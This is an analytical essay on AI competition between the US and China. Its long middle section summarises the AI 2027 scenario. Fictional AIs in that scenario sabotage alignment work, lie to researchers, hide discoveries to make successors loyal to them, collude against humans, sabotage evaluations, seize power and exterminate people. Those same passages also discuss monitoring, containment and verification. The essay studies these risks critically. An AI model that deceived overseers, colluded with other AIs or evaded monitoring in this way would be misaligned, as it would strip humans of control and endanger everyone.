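The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that adopts it most thoroughly. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Their benefits come late and are spread widely. To adopt them thoroughly, a country needs a great many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Ding rejects a common theory that a country rises by inventing the products of a new industry and dominating it while profits are high, because he thinks it misses how general-purpose technologies work.

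His main example is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany had the better scientists, and by 1913 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, the high technology of the day. The United States was ahead in using machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut and shape metal. American gunmakers had learned to make interchangeable parts with them, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars adopted the method. From 1862 the federal government gave the states land to fund colleges that taught engineering, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for screws, so skills and parts moved easily between industries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person was about a third higher than Germany's in 1870 and about 45% higher in 1913.

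American factories took decades to put electricity to use. Thomas Edison opened his first American power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took roughly another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing it with a single motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which required new factories and people who knew how to design them. German and American companies both sold excellent electrical equipment, and inventing it a few months earlier would have helped either country very little.

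The theory is based on only three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages over Germany, including a huge home market and cheap raw materials. The theory also assumes that people have to do the adapting. If an AI could redesign a factory by itself, adapting might take a few years instead of the forty it took with electricity.

Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) tries to measure how well countries adopt new technology compared with how well they invent it. A country has a diffusion deficit if adoption lags behind invention, as in the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite but was poor at getting new methods into ordinary factories. Using indicators from the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, Ding found that China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. People who judge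 China by its patents and top research papers would therefore overestimate its strength. However, the figures predate ChatGPT, and the Chinese government has since made diffusion the centre of its AI policy.

### AI Plus and open-weight models

In August 2025 China's State Council published the AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan doesn't specify how to calculate these percentages. A factory that rebuilds its production line around AI and a clerk who uses a chatbot once a month might both count as adopters, so China could reach 70% without much gain in productivity.

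Chinese companies help adoption by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. This also suits the companies, because a developer short of chips can't serve many customers itself, but if it gives the model away, other people can run it with their chips.

The best of these models is about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

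The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure has grown by a day every day since. It will fall again when a better open model comes out. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95, so these figures don't suggest that open models are steadily falling further behind.

How far open models lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Some open models may therefore score well partly because their training resembles the public tests. On hacking and other cybersecurity skills, Barry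 puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures measure the distance between China and the United States only roughly, because Chinese companies also have closed models and American companies have models they haven't released. They do show what a user gives up by choosing an open model, which for most purposes isn't much. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price. A company that translates manuals can wait four months for the same quality at a lower price. People who want the hardest work done will keep paying for the best models, and Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

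### One contest, two or five

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to win outright. He divides the competition into the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards that other countries use, and AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. The United States leads in models and is far ahead in compute, with about 70% of the world's total against China's 10%. But China could do better at selling cheap, slightly weaker AI abroad and at building AI into machines. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric bipolarity, in which two AI superpowers have different strengths.

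Kahl still thinks the frontier matters, and he worries that American sales of advanced H200 chips will help China catch up in everything else. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre count at least five races, including separate races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, similarly wants the United States to "win the AI future" by building more power stations, reviving its factories and getting companies to use AI. Otherwise, he thinks, China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

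Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, instead distinguishes the contest between the United States and China from the one other countries face. He thinks the two powers really are racing to build the best models, and that whichever comes second will fall further behind over time. No other country can control every layer of AI, from rare earths to chips to researchers, so each has to choose whom to depend on and bargain over the terms. These countries can still get most of what they want by adapting open models. A country such as Austria would waste money trying to build a frontier model when it could be training people to use one.

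The advice to smaller countries is sound as long as good open models keep coming. Späth expects them to, because companies can copy much of a leading model's ability cheaply by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. But he warns that this is only a pattern from recent years. The claim about the two superpowers is weaker. Späth shows that they have most of the chips and researchers, but not why a lead at the frontier would grow and make second place steadily worse. If distillation lets everyone else catch up within months, it should let China catch up too.

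### The case for the frontier: AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could be that reason. If a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, the developer with the best model also improves its models fastest.

Suppose a company needs six months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation makes its research 50% faster. The next generation takes four months, the one after that less than three, and the company builds four generations in about 14 months instead of 24. But research may get harder as the easy ideas run out. If each generation is 50% harder to build than the last, every one still takes six months, even though AI does more and more of the work.

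METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about which race is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

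Caution is warranted because the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. And AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

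Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress, and on 10 November the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

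Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its index of its own models' capability had risen at a steady rate, Decrypt reported that month. The company attributed the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview.

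The two statements can both be true. In the example where research gets harder, AI is essential to every new generation, but the pace never changes. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to sound confident, because in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that his lab was no longer at the frontier. METR's estimate deserves more weight than his remark, since METR is an outside organisation and took no payment from Anthropic. But the estimate covers only one company, and DeepMind's October figures are a counterexample. There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but the claim that acceleration will compound rests mostly on extrapolation.

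### When does a small lead grow?

Whether faster research widens a lead depends on how soon followers speed up too. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI doubles the leader's research pace. The table shows the lead a year later, measured as the time the follower would need, at its speed by then, to get to where the leader is at that point.

| What happens to the follower's pace | Lead after a year |
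|---|---|
| It stays the same | 15 months |
| It rises by half at once | 6 months |
| It doubles three months later | 3 months |
| It doubles at once | 1.5 months |

Having the best AI decides the outcome only if the future looks like the top row. That could happen if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only for its own research, leaving rivals nothing to distil, or if followers lacked the chips to run thousands of AI researchers, which is China's weak point. If followers keep getting the same tools a few months late, as they have so far, the lead stays about the same.

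Even a constant lead would matter more, though, because each month would contain more progress. At double speed, a three-month lag would equal six months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the speed, it would equal two and a half years, which could be enough to decide a war.

### How to tell which view is right

The two views lead to different predictions.

| What to watch | If the frontier decides | If adoption decides |
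|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag | Grows to a year or more | Stays at a few months |
| The best models | Developers keep them for their own research | Developers sell them as soon as they can |
| Productivity | Jumps first where the best models are | Rises first where people use AI well, whoever built it |
| The second-placed country | Falls behind in factories and weapons too | Leads in some fields |

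The first row favours adoption so far, since Epoch AI's average has risen only from three months to four. But public figures could miss a growing lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Raschka's comparison also covers only models that the public can use. The most useful new evidence would be data on the gap between what leading companies use internally and what they sell, which only the companies and a few evaluators currently know.

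Späth's example for the last row is the Chinese carmaker BYD. He says it uses AI and robots so heavily that one of its plants is about 97% autonomous. A BYD car comparable to Tesla's Model 3 costs 15% less to make than a Model 3 built at Tesla's Shanghai factory. Local wages can't explain much of that difference, but BYD also makes its own batteries, so it is hard to say how much is due to AI.

Both views could also be right at different times. Adoption may decide which country gains from today's AI, and then matter much less if research accelerates sharply. A government that doesn't know which future is coming might sensibly both protect its frontier companies from theft and spend more on teaching people to use AI. In one of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, China gains through deployment, and most countries would find that easier to prepare for than a superintelligence.

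### The risks of rushing AI into use

A race to adopt AI, like a race to superintelligence, can lead people to cut corners. Armies have the strongest reason to hurry, and they can race each other without superintelligence. Späth reports that AI helped American planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. One person checking them in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Ukraine says its drones attack only after a human confirms the target, but Späth expects armies to give up such checks because confirmation takes time and enemy jamming can cut the connection.

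Open-weight models carry their own risk because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. If open models really are six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity, defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws the closed models can exploit before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. A shorter lag would help poorer countries adopt AI but give defenders less time.

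Adoption targets can also lead officials to put AI into hospitals or courts before anyone has tested it there, since they can meet a 70% target however many mistakes the systems make. A treaty that limited only the training of larger models would not address this or the drones, because both are possible with existing models.

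## What happens in the race and slowdown endings of AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story in which a small lead at the frontier decides the outcome. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Vice President Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, AI speeds up AI research until each week brings a year's worth of progress, and a committee then has to decide whether to keep going.

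### The story up to the vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid singling out real companies by inventing two: OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 China's leader starts to merge the country's AI research into one project under DeepCent, which is short of chips and about six months behind OpenBrain.

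By early 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain has twice as much compute as all of China, so Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind. They approach American diplomats about arms control, without success.

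In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and where nobody could check whether an answer was honest, it rewarded answers that looked honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to continue its research and gain influence, with almost no concern for what people want. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

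OpenBrain's safety team finds two signs of this. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage that work. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no work-related reason to. Neither sign is proof. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3, but the company's leaders fear that a pause would let China take the lead.

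In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The reader then chooses an ending.

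### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to pursue a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them to understand.

In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which soon persuades the committee to give it more freedom. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that America could use AI to overthrow his government, and his safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Superintelligence arrives in December, probably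 the last month in which people could have kept control.

In 2028 DeepCent's newest model recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. To arm faster, both governments create special economic zones that AI runs with few rules, and by the end of the year the factories there produce a million robots a month.

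In 2029, the United States and China sign a treaty to end their arms buildup and replace their superintelligent AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The old AIs proposed the treaty and designed Consensus-1, so it inherits their goals. In mid-2030, it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

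Even the race ending includes a peace treaty, under which international monitors watch America install the new model, Consensus-1. The monitors can confirm that a chip runs Consensus-1, but they can't tell what its goals are. Better inspection of data centres would not have helped, because both governments kept to the treaty.

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan asked Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, why Agent-4 can align its successor when OpenBrain's researchers failed to align Agent-4. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as the humans did, and that an AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people find it to instil new ones. Those are reasonable guesses, but nobody has tested them on anything like Agent-4. If alignment were equally hard for AIs, Agent-5 might turn against Agent-4 as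 well, but that would probably not make people safer.

The team behind AI 2027 is less sure about extinction than about the loss of control. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that he thinks a misaligned AI in charge of the world would probably not kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources. When they wrote the scenario, many of his co-authors put the chance of extinction in that case close to 50%.

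### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, making its alignment team five times as large. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and catches them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inner workings of AI models, and had hidden its discoveries so that it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

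The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. The researchers avoid training it to make this reasoning look good, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot for long without someone noticing. This transparency makes it less capable. It can speed up research on algorithms to about 20 times the pace of unaided humans, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

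OpenBrain needs another way to stay ahead of DeepCent. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders don't resist, because they get a place in the merged project.

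The two-team formula implies that removing American competitors does little for safety when the closest rival is Chinese. In the story, the merger helps because it gives OpenBrain more compute, which lets it use a less capable model without falling far behind.

By December OpenBrain and DeepCent have about equally capable AI, but OpenBrain has five times the compute. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Both countries already have engineers working on ways to verify an agreement. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology to expose cheating. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

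In January 2028 OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. OpenBrain's researchers had taken the time to train many versions, read each one's reasoning to see how its goals had gone wrong, and adjust the training. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without losing ground, so the Chinese government settles for a quick alignment method that doesn't work, and the model stays misaligned.

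By February OpenBrain is ahead again. Its next model, Safer-3, gives the President three strategies. America can hold back and let China overtake it, race until it can defeat China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race, a strategy summed up in the story as "We win, they lose".

Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4. Some people at OpenBrain beg for more time to check it, because AIs wrote most of the tests and the argument that it is safe. But OpenBrain goes on because DeepCent is close behind. In the race ending, the same reason decided the vote six months earlier.

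At a summit in June, American diplomats warn China that its latest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model, but the Chinese suspect a trick. China instead runs a set of evaluations designed by the Americans, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it sabotaged the tests.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and asks what it would get for betraying the country. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will receive most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In return for a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 will help overthrow the Chinese government. They also write a second, attractive peace treaty for the public. As in the race ending, both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the treaty and, secretly, the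 AIs' own deal. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, and both governments sign it.

Life improves quickly for most people after that. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese government. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is under American control.

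### A national slowdown and a late treaty

In the slowdown ending, America decides to slow down in a vote that China has no part in, and the rivalry between them never stops. America merges its AI companies partly to stay ahead of China. The slowdown is also short. Safer-2 is about as capable in January as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain loses about three months of progress. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, compared with December 2027 in the race ending.

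The table lists the chances for an agreement between the United States and China in both endings.

| Date | Ending | Who wants a deal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Before the split | China | American diplomats don't take up the offer |
| November 2027 | Race | China | The President refuses to pause |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | China | The two sides agree on nothing |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-3 lists it as an option | The President decides to race |
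| July 2028 | Slowdown | The two countries' AIs | Both governments sign a treaty |
| 2029 | Race | The two countries' AIs | Both governments sign a treaty |

In both endings the treaty comes after superintelligence, so it can't give anyone more time to make superintelligence safe and only settles who gets what afterwards. The AIs negotiate the real terms in both endings. Human negotiators fail whenever they try, even in December 2027, when the two countries' systems are about equally capable. Zaidi and Dafoe suggested that a fair nuclear deal might have been easier between equals, but in the story equals still can't reach a deal because each side fears that the other will cheat.

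It is doubtful whether the treaty of July 2028 in the slowdown ending counts as cooperation between the United States and China. China's leaders agree to a peace treaty, while the American government knows about a second agreement, made with China's own AI, that will help bring those leaders down. The AIs deceive both governments in the race ending, but here they deceive only China's, and the American government benefits.

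The two endings differ because OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 properly in only one of them. Agent-4 is equally misaligned in both, so the story doesn't suggest that a race with China makes AI turn against people. The race matters because it gives the committee a reason to ignore the warning signs. Even in the slowdown ending, the President chooses to race just four months after the vote to slow down, so the choice isn't between racing China and making peace with it, as readers might assume from the endings' titles.

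### How the authors wrote the endings

According to *AI 2027*, the authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, without planning it in advance, and then added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome that began in much the same way.

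*AI 2027* warns that its slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. It favors the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but doesn't endorse many of the choices that follow. *AI 2040*, a later scenario by the same team, contains their recommendations.

Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly to find out what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't make the necessary politics seem realistic. Their failure reflects how they see governments, but it doesn't show that a longer slowdown is impossible, since there may be a believable treaty that the five of them didn't think of in 2025.

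The method also makes the story smoother than real life. Lifland pointed out that if an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out. Over the 32 months from publication to December 2027, such an event would have a 62% chance of happening at least once. He thinks the scenario should perhaps have included more surprises. A war or a financial crisis could have delayed OpenBrain more than the committee's vote did.

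### How much luck the slowdown needs

When Filan suggested that humanity is luckier in the slowdown ending than it has any right to expect, Lifland agreed. The people in the story can't be very confident that things will go well, he said, because they have only a few months and the race is still on. Several things have to go right:

- The safety team has to catch Agent-4 in the first place. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would.
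- The isolated copies have to contradict one another, and the researchers have to understand what Agent-4 was hiding.
- A new training method has to produce an aligned model by January.
- China has to keep the peace while America pulls ahead, although it has considered war.
- The committee members, some of whom dream of taking over the world, have to refrain from doing so.

If each of these had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would happen about 17% of the time. The 70% is only an illustration, and success at one step might make the next more likely. But a story can seem believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The race ending also needs particular things to happen, but fewer of them have to go right, because only Agent-4 has to solve a hard problem.

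Even the good ending, the slowdown, leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful AI. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second description is a little harsh, because the committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028 and might later give up its power, though nothing in the story forces it to.

The AI Futures Project has since questioned parts of the slowdown. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once it knows the model is misaligned. With domestic rivals so close, the government would have to restrain or merge the companies at the start of a slowdown, instead of a month into it.

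### What has changed since 2025

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to treat 2027 as a firm prediction. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecast can have a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030, for example, if it has a long tail of later dates. In July 2025, they had already pushed back their median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half.

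Their estimates then moved closer again. One milestone they follow is the "automated coder", an AI good enough at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

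These forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They therefore can't be used to estimate how likely the slowdown ending is, and they wouldn't be wrong if a government did slow AI development.

The scenario has been less accurate about China. In the story, the Chinese government starts to merge its AI companies in mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign of this. The scenario's estimate that Chinese AI would be about six months behind looks roughly right. One index puts the gap at four months, though the update says the true gap is probably larger.

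The size of that gap matters more to the committee's choice than whether the year is 2027 or 2029. In the story, the slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months, which is more than its two-month lead. With the six-month lead it had in 2026, it could have built Safer-2 and stayed about three months ahead without taking over its competitors' compute. DeepCent caught up largely because it stole Agent-2, so better security at OpenBrain in February might have made the October vote much easier.

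## What would a cooperative slowdown require?

In *AI 2027*, human negotiators never reach a deal in time to slow AI development. In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the agreement Plan A and recommends it, but doesn't predict that it will happen.

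In this scenario, unusually, America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it would benefit, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The scenario can therefore be used to explore whether a deal would hold if China acted in its own interest, but it assumes that the US government would want one.

In 2029 the two governments agree and stop all new training for about six months while they set up inspections. From 2030 they let AI improve again until about 2035, when it matches top human experts, and hold it there until 2040. Even this would feel very fast. By the mid-2030s, the economy would be about twice as large each year as the year before, and just 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

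### Finding the chips

The deal depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Under Plan A, the two governments order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch the factories.

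To find existing chips, inspectors start with the largest data centres, which are too big and use too much electricity to hide. They trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of chips this way, but assume each side will hide as many as it can.

A comment on the team's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes their estimate that China could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. If China has 10% of the world's compute, as Kahl estimated, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's.

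Smuggling gives some idea of how hard the search would be. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors with access to Chinese records should do better than outsiders. Still, 660,000 is more than the 500,000 or so that a secret Chinese project has in one version of the story.

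Such a secret project would be slow. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong, the team put the world's total compute at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with about half used for AI research. The secret project would have 200 times less compute than the legal ones. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the last stage of progress to superintelligence take six times as long. If that held for each further tenfold cut, work that took the legal projects a year would take the secret project about 60 years. But the secret project could also use algorithms that the legal projects discovered, so the team expects it to need somewhat more than a decade.

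### Looking inside the data centres

The two governments then move nearly all the chips they have found into licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect. Some centres are allowed only to run approved existing models, while others may also train new ones. To tell whether a centre is training models or only running them, auditors need monitoring equipment inside the building.

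Astral Codex Ten expects this equipment to take one or two years to prepare. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), says it would take a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would put special-purpose devices in each data centre and use a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to test a rival's claims without exposing its secrets. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post explaining one such proposal, warns that many pieces still need extensive work.

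The halt in 2029 gives engineers some of the time they need. It should be easier to confirm that nobody is training a new model than to check that everyone is training only permitted ones.

### Open research and a shared ceiling

Under the team's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would publish nearly all their research, including algorithms and code. The main exception would be model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models.

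The main reason given for publishing the research is that regulators would make better decisions. If the research stayed secret, officials would have to rely on experts from the companies they were regulating. Publication would also weaken one motive for racing. A company might let its AI reason in a form that people can't read, which could make the AI stronger but would remove a useful safety check. Today it may do this for fear that a rival will do it first. If rivals could copy the method immediately, the company would gain little from taking the risk.

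But publication would also help secret projects. The paper compares four levels of openness and includes guesses about how much of the legal projects' progress in algorithms would leak.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, who publish edited reports | 47% |
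| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | 14% |
| Full halt | No large-scale research takes place | Nothing new to leak |

They call these estimates very rough and say they aren't security experts. They recommend the first arrangement because they think bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects.

To keep the weights from leaking too, the research data centres could send out only about one megabyte of data per second. At that speed, a thief could still copy a two-terabyte model in 23 days, and only a model of more than 300 terabytes would take ten years. The plan therefore also depends on people noticing the theft in the public record of all outgoing data.

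Openness might not slow research by itself, since many researchers like to publish. A podcaster who interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author, reported in the LessWrong discussion that Dean accepted this and said most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The two governments would therefore set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it at the same rate for both countries. They would ban the most dangerous new methods and let AI improve mainly by using more chips, which inspectors can count.

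According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, they would almost completely stop raising the ceiling in about 2035. The AI 2040 team thinks guards, constant monitoring and slow connections could contain a misaligned AI as clever as a top human expert, but not a superintelligence. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment until 2040. The team told a sceptical reader that the pause would have to come earlier if containment proved too weak at that level.

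By that time both countries would have far more chips than when they signed. The proposed way to stop either from leaving the deal and using those chips to race is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before losing them. The same would happen to America's chips in Mongolia.

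A reader objected that Mongolia's power grid could supply only about two of today's largest training runs. The team replied that AI on this scale would need new power stations anyway, so the countries could build them in Mongolia.

### Why would each side sign?

The country that is behind has the simpler reason to sign, because a tie that neither side can break is better than losing. If winning is worth 1 and losing and disaster are both worth 0, racing is worth *q*(1 − *r*) to a country, where *r* is the probability that racing leads to disaster and *q* is the probability that the country wins if it doesn't. The country should sign if a tie is worth more than that.

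Suppose a tie is worth 0.5, the risk of disaster is 10%, and China has a 20% chance of winning to America's 80%. Racing is then worth 0.18 to China, so it signs a slowdown agreement, but 0.72 to America, so it refuses. America would sign only if the risk of disaster were above 37.5% or a tie were worth more than 0.72.

The authors expect both to change in the deal's favour. After alarming incidents, American leaders conclude that nobody is in control, and the wealth expected from advanced AI is so great that sharing it costs little. But a large American lead gives China its reason to sign and America a reason to refuse. In this example, both countries would be most willing to sign if they were level, because racing would then be worth only 0.45 to each.

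The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but says China is ahead in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it would have much less reason to sign, while America would have more.

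A deal that is good for China might also be bad for its rulers. One reader argued that the deal would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but leave Xi Jinping and his circle with less power over them. Another answered that those leaders would be in more danger if America won. That is plausible, but it would again persuade them only if they believed America was about to win.

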